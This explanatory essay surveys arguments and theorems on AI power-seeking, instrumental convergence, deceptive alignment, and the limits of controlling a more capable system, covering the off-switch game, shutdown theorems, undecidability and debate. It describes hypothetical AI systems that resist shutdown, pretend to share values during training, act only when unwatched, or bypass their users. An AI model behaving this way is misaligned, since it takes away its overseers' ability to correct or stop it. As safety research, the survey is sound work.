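Omohundro argues that a goal-seeking system will try to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and clarify what it wants. He calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing system that people also want to use for checkers. The system has to decide how much each game is worth, and it can do this with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. It then has a reason to protect that function from tampering.

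Bostrom accepts the basic idea but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of many other things they want, not because they have a drive to file them. In his version of instrumental convergence, Bostrom predicts that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things would help with so many final goals in so many situations.

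In Russell's argument about being switched off, an agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and nothing else would achieve it equally well. Software can copy itself, so a program might have no reason to protect any one copy as long as others with the same goal keep running.

Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goal is more fundamental to such a program than survival. This is a problem for control, because a system that judges a correction by its present goal will have a reason to stop people from fixing a mistake in that goal. There are exceptions, such as the agent in the previous section that changes its goal to please its programmers. Bostrom adds that an agent may delete part of its goal to save memory if that part will almost never affect a decision.

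Nearly any project also needs matter, energy or computing power, and a modest goal doesn't always limit how much of these an agent will want. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources forever to recount them and check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but an agent with nothing better to do would still gain by continuing. Even a slight preference for saving electricity would soon end the checking, which makes the example less worrying.

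Bostrom accepts that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for using them, or whose equally powerful rivals already hold them. Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it requires either. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

An agent may also help people only because doing so serves some other goal. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate as long as cooperation got it more digits. Bostrom warns that it would try to destroy people as soon as it expected to get more digits that way. Its good behaviour while weak would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave once powerful.

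### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) responds to sceptics who suspected that these arguments projected human ambition onto machines. It uses a mathematical model with no psychology in it. An agent in the model moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, set by a reward function. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much reward as possible.

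Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state or walk into a hallway that leads to three other end states. Once it enters any of these four end states, it must stay there forever. A computer draws the reward of every state at random, independently and from the same distribution. If the agent cares only about the long run, it will head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the agent will avoid shutdown three times in four. With 99 end states beyond the hallway, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100, simply because shutdown would be only one of 100 equally likely options.

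An impatient agent is less likely to avoid shutdown. The discount rate, γ, is the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. At γ = 0 the agent compares only the hallway and shutdown, and each is equally likely to offer the higher reward, so the chance that it avoids shutdown is 50%. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, that chance is 1/2 + γ/4, which rises to 75% as γ approaches 1.

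Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it as follows:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the agent's current state s. V* is the highest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the current reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, the agent's power in shutdown is 1/2. Its power in the hallway is 3/4, because the best of three random rewards between 0 and 1 averages 3/4.

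The general result doesn't require independent draws. It compares a reward function with all the versions of it made by swapping rewards between states. Suppose a designer who wants the agent to shut down gives shutdown a reward of 10 and the other end states 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and in the other 18 a patient agent goes into the hallway. For any reward function, at least as many of the swapped versions favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

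The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, so it never makes a mistake in pursuing reward.
- The environment has a symmetry. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that relabelling the states would turn every course open to the agent in the smaller set into one open to it in the larger. The agent must also have no other way into either set.
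- With an exact copy, the result holds at any discount rate. In the hallway example the copy isn't exact, because the agent spends a step in the hallway first. The general result then covers only agents that maximise their average reward over the long run.

No real system is optimal, but Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents and also extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further extension from 2023, in which Krakovna and Kramár argue that an agent with a learned goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

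Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't optimise reward. Developers use reward to strengthen some kinds of behaviour during training, and the resulting system may pursue something other than reward, or nothing in particular. So we can't infer how common power-seeking would be among likely AI systems from the share of reward functions that favour it.

### From useful power to catastrophe

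The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- Power would help an agent to succeed, for a wide range of final goals and situations.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

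Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Even fewer people want to rule the world than would rob a bank. So power can be useful to nearly every agent even if many agents don't seek it, and an agent that seeks some power may not be willing to disempower humanity to get more. The usual argument that AI threatens humanity's future depends on the stronger claim that AI agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity.

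The comparison with people is a little too comforting, since some people with a real chance to take absolute power over a country have done so. But it shows that an agent's other goals matter as much as its reasons for wanting power.

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the claim about catastrophe. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Resistance to shutdown would matter a great deal if an agent were already trying to disempower people, because they couldn't turn it off, but it is no reason to think that an agent would try. Seeking power, as Turner and colleagues define it, doesn't imply trying to disempower people either, since an agent that wants to save the whales also seeks a better position from which to save them.

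Thorstad then replaces the example's single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and each state there stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. With 97 such states and three end states beyond the hallway, random rewards put the best state in Dreamland 97 times in 100, so a patient agent would nearly always go there. Defenders of the theorem could reply that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same. But then the number of states would no longer matter, so they couldn't conclude that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

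This is a serious problem for arguments that count states, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a count. A paperclip maximiser would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because neither contains paperclips.

Swapping rewards also reveals little about any actual agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values reversed would rob her, but that doesn't make it an accident that Thorstad doesn't. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements of his values would lead him to harm her, but he would be no more likely to do it. His upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and he expects the same of an AI's training.

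### Agents with random goals

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would choose if people knew nothing about its desires. He treats the desires as random and finds that a rational agent would still be more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He doesn't find a general tendency to gather resources. One reason is that an agent with random desires is as likely to dislike a world full of its own factories as to like it.

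Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. This isn't very reassuring, since an agent could keep people around without leaving them any power.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence claim. He also imagines an agent that has random goals and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. The random process favours no outcome and allows any set of preferences, though the agent almost certainly cares about something. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

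If position A lets an agent do everything it could do in position B and more, a random agent is more likely to choose A, because it never loses by doing so and sometimes gains. It is almost certain to choose A if, whatever it could do in B, it could do in A with a slightly higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers.

Staying alive usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a living agent can choose to do nothing and get roughly what would have happened if it had died. Free information never reduces its power, because the agent can ignore it. Gallow objects that power can be defined in a way that makes it useful, which makes the claim that goals converge on power true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would give something up or take a risk to get more power, which is what matters if people are in its way.

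Most real choices involve trade-offs, and it may then be impossible to rank the options by how much power they give. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost raises one outcome's chance to 25% and splits the remaining 75% equally among the other nine.

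| | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding the only bad outcome | 100% | About 92% |
| Chance of getting the only good outcome | About 11% | 25% |

Suppose an agent can have either the power to veto an outcome or the power to make one more likely. An agent that hates one outcome and loves the rest will choose the veto, while an agent that loves only one outcome will choose the boost. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

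Agents' behavior is easier to predict when near-absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would hardly face these trade-offs, so most agents would want that power. Whether they would try to get it depends on their alternatives. Suppose an agent would get 60% of what it wants by cooperating with people, everything by seizing control, and nothing if it tried and failed. It would gain by trying only if its chance of success was above 60%. If cooperation got it 95% of what it wanted, the chance would have to be above 95%. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting behavior in a world where many agents hold one another in check and seeking power has serious downsides.

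Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, which gives each of them absolute power over the order. But people probably wouldn't defer to an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs, so it could gain power over the outcome only by taking some from them.

### Errors in training

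Nobody builds an AI by drawing its goals at random, and Tarsney says he has given no argument that real systems' goals will be anything close to random. This is a sound objection to the counting arguments. But training can still produce a dangerous goal if it misses the intended goal and produces one for which power is useful.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how this could happen. One cause is a mis-specified reward, which doesn't match what the designers want. In 2017, researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the people giving the rewards. Similarly, an AI that earns reward for profitable trades might learn to manipulate the market.

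An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent in a simple game to open boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. In a new version with plenty of keys and few boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. It was competently pursuing a goal its designers hadn't intended. Ngo and colleagues point out that better planning can make this failure worse.

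Some features of training could favour goals that make power useful. Because many real tasks require money or other resources, training may reward acquiring them so often that a system comes to want them for their own sake. A goal learned on short tasks might also extend to much longer ones, just as InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Punishing a system for seeking power may not help, because it could learn to seek power only when nobody is watching.

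Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they are large enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to people losing power, or so much weight to something else that enough of it would outweigh that loss. For example, a delivery system might give itself one point per parcel and subtract a million points for taking control away from people. It would seize control to deliver another billion parcels, but not another thousand.

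Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which Thorstad presents as evidence that capable models won't take a badly worded goal literally. The refusal is good evidence against the old worry that a machine wouldn't understand what people meant, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power. As Ngo and colleagues note, training selects for whatever scores well, so a system can understand what its developers want without making that its goal.

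Thorstad's argument about the size of the errors is stronger. The claw and the key collector are simple systems with minor failures, and neither comes close to showing that an AI would disempower humanity. They show how training can produce the wrong goal, but not how often it will produce a catastrophic one.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a reason to expect smaller errors in an AI's values. Yudkowsky had worried that people specifying human values might leave one out, such as the dislike of boredom, with disastrous results. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose, a mistake that programs trained on many pictures of faces almost never make. If an AI learned values as well as these programs learn faces, its values might differ from a typical person's no more than other people's do.

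Grace accepts that the comparison fails if training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share people's values, because its real goals could then be almost anything. Ngo and colleagues explain why training might not remove such a system. If it behaves as its developers want, training is less likely to change its goals and the developers are more likely to deploy it. A system with almost any long-term goal would therefore have a reason to behave well until training was over. This is another case of instrumental convergence, and it means developers can't tell from good behavior in training alone whether a system shares people's values or is pretending to.

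The argument that most goals give a reason to seek power depends on goals that extend far enough into the future. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time getting rich to invest in better chess. Many useful systems may also work towards a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. For example, a cleaning robot made of a huge number of simple rules could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to do it. Employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, and they may prefer the same in machines.

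How much this protects people depends on the work they give AI systems. A system that ran a company or a long research programme would probably need to plan years ahead and find methods that nobody had suggested, so it would have much more use for money, computing power and freedom from interference than a system that cleans houses.

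## What has been proved about controlling a more capable system

A system's reasons to seek power would matter less if people could check the system before running it, or build it with no reason to resist them. Researchers have proved theorems about both approaches, most of them discouraging.

### The halting problem and harmful programs

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, even though many individual cases are easy to judge.

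Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Containment, as they define it, blocks a system from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. This requires a checker that takes any program with its input and correctly answers whether running it will do harm. They prove that no such checker exists:

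1. Suppose that it does exist.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T stops. If T runs forever, nobody gets hurt.
4. Ask the checker about the new program. If it answers "harmful", T stops, and if it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T, which Turing proved impossible.

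To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system can run any program an ordinary computer can, and that it has at least one way to harm people. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a laptop connected to factory machinery also satisfies them. The theorem is therefore about programs in general and has little to do with intelligence. People have run software without a perfect checker for decades. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use phones anyway. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, and think the best possible checker would have a very small but nonzero error rate.

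Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953. He proved that any yes-or-no question about what programs do, rather than how they are written, is undecidable if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses results of this kind to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. But an overseer may not need to predict every action. For example, anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them at chess, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it or something like it.

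### What undecidability leaves open

Undecidability means that no single method works for every program, but people can still settle particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No general method can identify them. When the paper came out, the record holder among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 rivals would ever stop. In 2024 an online group with many amateur members settled all the remaining cases, and a computer checked the proof. This is only modestly encouraging, because programs with six states are much harder to settle and an AI system is vastly larger than either.

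A checker can also avoid the theorem by rejecting some safe programs. The compiler for the programming language Rust, for example, normally rejects any program that it can't show to be free of certain memory errors, including some that have none. Programmers accept this and rewrite their code. A checker for AI could likewise approve only what it could prove safe, but it might reject nearly everything useful.

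Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend building systems from components already proved to have the desired property, instead of trying to check systems after building them. Engineers would combine the components only in ways that preserve the property, and could build infinitely many different systems this way.

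Limits on running time help too. A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so someone could in principle test it on every possible input. This makes the problem decidable but not practical to solve, since a message of just 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions. Melo and colleagues suggest a more practical method, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default, so that every final output passes the check. They acknowledge that the hard part is writing a program that detects harm.

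An agent is harder to check because it runs a model repeatedly, with no guarantee that it will ever stop. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, proposes a step counter that forces the agent into a final state it can't leave. This makes the agent's alignment decidable but doesn't make the agent aligned. An agent that stops after an hour could still, within that hour, start something that does harm a year later.

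Alfonseca and colleagues think that restricted programs won't help contain a superintelligence, because people will want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, with the state of the world as its input. Their theorem doesn't prove this prediction about engineering, but there is a serious problem behind it, because a proof about a program covers its outputs, while harm depends on what those outputs lead to. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers the effects of a new drug or an economic policy.

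### Yampolskiy's wider case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that researchers assume the problem has a solution, though nobody has proved it. To show what control could mean, he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
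- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and drives the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

A car that follows orders literally is dangerous, and one that makes every decision leaves the passenger with no control. Yampolskiy argues that the two options between these extremes trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

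He also claims to prove that explicit control is impossible, using the order "Disobey!" He argues that a machine given this order is out of control whatever it does, because obeying the order means disobeying it. This shows only that no person or machine can carry out every possible order. The car could still stop when its passenger told it to, even though it couldn't consistently obey "Disobey!"

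The conflict between safety and control is real, but Yampolskiy sets the very high standard of complete safety and complete control with 100% certainty. He says partial safety doesn't count when human survival is at stake. But people have never had that certainty about nuclear weapons either, and a 1% risk of catastrophe is much better than a 50% risk. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Yudkowsky, himself pessimistic, that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so one working design would refute it.

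His point about malicious users is harder to answer. An AI that obeys everyone will also obey murderers. To refuse bad orders, it has to decide which orders are bad, and then ordinary users lose some control too. Developers can choose which kinds of orders it refuses, but they can't give every user full control and also protect everyone else.

### Requisite variety

Yampolskiy supports his case with results from other fields, including the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then even the best regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R.

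Rock, paper, scissors is a simple example. A player who sees the opponent's move before choosing can always win with all three responses. With only rock and paper, there must be at least 3/2 different outcomes, and therefore at least two, so the player can't win every time. Similarly, if an AI could cause a million different problems and its supervisors had only a thousand responses, there would be at least a thousand different outcomes, most of which the supervisors probably wouldn't like.

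But this holds only if the same response to different problems leads to different outcomes. Switching a system off can be the right response to many different problems, because the outcome is nearly the same each time. The law is therefore a much bigger obstacle to steering a superior system in detail than to stopping it, as long as the system can't interfere with the switch. People can also use other machines to give themselves more responses.

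Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that the simplest of the most successful regulators must be a model of what it regulates. A regulator needs to model only what affects the outcome it is meant to control, so the theorem doesn't imply that people would have to understand a superintelligence completely to control it. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm without a model of the weather.

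Ashby's more worrying remark is that a regulator that responds to errors can't be perfect, because it learns about disturbances only from its own failures. People who plan to correct an AI after they see it do harm have the same problem. Their plan works for small mistakes but not for one they can't undo.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, the machine's only aim is to benefit a person, but it is unsure what she wants. It can switch itself off, act before she can stop it, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

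Suppose the action is worth either +40 or −60 to her, with equal chances. Acting immediately is worth −10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 20. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth:

½ × (1 − p) × 40 + ½ × p × (−60) = 20 − 50p

This is above 0 if p is below 0.4. If she makes mistakes more often than that, the machine does best to switch itself off, which is safe but not useful. The result is more worrying when the machine is confident that the action is good.

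| Machine's confidence that the action is worth +40 | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting | Waits only if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 20 − 50p | 40% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 − 42p | 1/7, or about 14% |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 − 40.2p | About 1.5% |

In the last two rows, a machine that doesn't wait will go ahead without her permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, the machine can't gain by disabling its switch, however confident it is. For a person who does make mistakes, they derive a formula that applies when the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

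Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is how much better waiting is than the machine's next best option. μ is the machine's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures its uncertainty about that value. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess, and E[π′] is how strongly her willingness to allow the action rises with its true value. Uncertainty therefore makes waiting more attractive, but only if her decisions carry information about what is good for her. If the machine is certain, σ² is zero and it gains nothing from being overruled.

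It would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch in a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and a superintelligence might reasonably think of adults as we think of the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A machine made as uncertain as possible would be bad at choosing useful actions, and the problem would get worse as the number of possible actions grew. The uncertainty also may not last. In the game, the machine can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn about her wishes from those sources, and then decide for itself.

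Uncertainty also doesn't help if designers make the machine uncertain about the wrong thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and learn what causes it. The AI would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would resist people who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging everyone, because their objection wouldn't change its goal.

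### When the machine knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine may have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

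| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The assistant bypasses the user on old code because that code can do little damage.

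Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that knows everything the person knows never needs to wait for her decision. If the machine could tell her everything it knew, she could make the decision just as well. But a superintelligence may know far more than a person could take in, and even giving her more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, sometimes makes the machine defer less.

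In these games the machine has exactly the person's goals, so she still benefits when it bypasses her. Real developers can't count on a machine having their goals, and they want an off switch mainly for cases where its goals are wrong. An argument that a machine should defer because it shares the person's goals doesn't apply in those cases.

### The shutdown theorems

Soares and colleagues look for a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown even if its goals were wrong. They want an agent that:

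- shuts down when someone presses the button;
- doesn't try to prevent this;
- doesn't try to cause it;
- makes sure that any agents it builds also obey the button;
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The obvious method, rewarding the agent for shutting down, gives it a reason to prevent shutdown if the reward is too small and to cause shutdown if the reward is too large. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for finishing its work, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button first. If shutdown is worth nothing, the agent's expected score is 90 points, so it would give up almost 10 points to disable the button. If shutdown is worth 200 points, the agent has an incentive to get someone to press the button, and it might do something terrible to make that happen.

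A more careful method, called utility indifference, sets the reward for shutdown equal to the reward the agent would otherwise have expected, so the agent won't give up anything to make a shutdown more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. It won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines it builds obey the button, because it gains nothing by doing so.

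The agent also has a reason to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so just watching is worth 5 points on average. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the indifference rule gives the agent the same 10 points after tails. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 points instead of 5.

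The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved more general results, which don't require the agent to have a utility function. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets out conditions that seem harmless, such as planning at least one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that many agents will plausibly think they can do more good by continuing to run, and so will try to prevent shutdown.

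An agent could avoid this by having no preference about the button, but Thornley shows that a useful agent will usually have one. Suppose an agent discovers facts and always prefers more of them. It might find between 0 and 5 facts in a short run that ends in shutdown, or between 0 and 5 in a long run, which makes 36 possible comparisons. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 1 fact in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to that same long run. Each of the 6 long-run outcomes can therefore be matched with indifference to at most one short-run outcome, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 comparisons.

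His last theorem shows that a patient agent, one that accepts less now to get more later, will in some cases also make a sacrifice now to control whether someone presses the button later. More patient agents will sacrifice more. This is a problem because patience is much of what makes an agent useful for long projects.

Developers might train an agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley thinks nobody can yet be confident that this dislike would be strong enough, or that it would cover every kind of tampering the agent might think of.

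*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) explores the opposite approach, which is to give an AI the goal of being shut down. The hope is that an AI that escaped control would turn itself off. The danger, as with an excessive reward for shutdown, is that it would threaten people to make them press the shutdown button. The paper argues that designers can overcome this problem.

### Giving up complete preferences

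Thornley's own solution is to drop a condition called completeness. Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences aren't always complete. Someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician probably won't decide on music because it pays an extra dollar a year, as they would if they were exactly indifferent.

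Thornley wants to train agents to have this kind of gap between shorter and longer runs. The agent would prefer more facts to fewer in runs of equal length but have no preference between runs of different lengths. Under some further conditions, it would then ignore how its actions change the chance of shutdown.

For example, suppose an agent will find 2 facts if people shut it down early and 10 if they don't, with equal chances. If it resists shutdown, it will find one fact fewer in either case, but the chance of an early shutdown will fall to 1%. An ordinary agent resists because that raises its average from 6 facts to about 8.9. Thornley's agent compares the early-shutdown outcomes and the later ones separately. It finds 2 facts instead of 1 in the first case and 10 instead of 9 in the second if it doesn't resist, so it doesn't.

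A common objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit an agent that has them. Someone who has no preference between two careers might swap medicine for music, and then music for a slightly worse job in medicine than the one they started with. An agent can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. But critics worry that an agent that plans this carefully will start to act as if its preferences were complete, so the theorems would apply to it again.

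It is also unclear whether developers can train a powerful system to have such preferences, or whether the preferences would survive later training. Even if the preferences survived, the agent might do a lot of harm before anyone pressed the button. It would also have little reason of its own to repair a broken button, so the proposal solves only part of the problem that Soares and colleagues described.

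*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another, which could let obedience to the shutdown button come before everything else. But Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that had to preserve its shutdown mechanism above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it still worked.

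### Checking answers that nobody could find

Some mathematical results are also encouraging for weak supervisors, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a child can check a completed sudoku that took an expert an hour to solve.

This suggests a way round the undecidability result. People could require whoever builds a program, including a superintelligence, to supply a proof that the program is safe, instead of trying to decide for themselves whether an arbitrary program is safe. A simple checker could then reject any program without a valid proof. People would still have to define "safe" correctly, but they wouldn't have to be as intelligent as the system that wrote the proof.

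Many questions have no short proof that a person could check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed a method called debate for such questions. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides who wins.

Suppose one debater claims to know the sum of a million numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. The opponent says the total is wrong. The first debater must then state the sum of each half, and the opponent picks the half it thinks is wrong. They keep halving the list until, after about 20 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge looks it up. If the original total was wrong, at least one half had to be wrong at every stage, so a good opponent can always lead the judge to an error. If the total was right, the judge will never find an error in an honest debater's claims.

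Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides in a debate play optimally, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can reach the right answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take an astronomical amount of time. With only one debater, the same judge could handle only problems whose solutions are short enough to check directly, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

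Optimal play is a big assumption. A dishonest debater might give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find in a reasonable time. The honest debater would know that the conclusion was probably wrong but couldn't point to the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published prover-estimator debate, a version of debate meant to deal with arguments that contain a hidden mistake. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't need to find the hidden mistake. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater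 can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

The most important assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. An argument that needs 1,000 independent steps to be true is unstable, because it is about 90% likely to hold if each step is 99.99% likely but only about 37% likely if each is 99.9% likely. Nobody could estimate the steps accurately enough to tell these cases apart. The method therefore needs true claims to have arguments that are less sensitive to small errors, and nobody knows how many important truths do.

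Debate also depends on a judge who is reliable about the simplest claims, and on training that gets the systems to debate nearly as well as they can. Experiments can test how closely people and current models meet these conditions. But even a perfect debate only gives people the right answer to a question, and doesn't stop a system from acting without a debate.

The theorems rule out a universal guarantee that a more capable system will stay under control, but they don't settle whether people could control a particular system well enough. That depends partly on how many chances the system has to do harm. A checker that missed one harmful action in a million might be acceptable for a system that attempted ten a year, but probably not for millions of copies that each attempted one a day.

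## How people control other people, and whether it carries over to AI

Governments, employers and armies already control people, who have human-level intelligence, without a theorem guaranteeing that they can. Most soldiers obey orders and most accountants don't steal, although many of them could do a lot of damage if they tried. This control is imperfect, but it works well enough without the overseers being more intelligent than the people they oversee. Whether it would work on AI depends on why it works on people.

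### What makes people controllable

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observed that people are equal enough for the weakest to be able to kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others, so even the most capable person has reason to fear the rest. Other facts about people also help to keep them under control, but many of them may not hold for an AI system, even one with only human-level ability.

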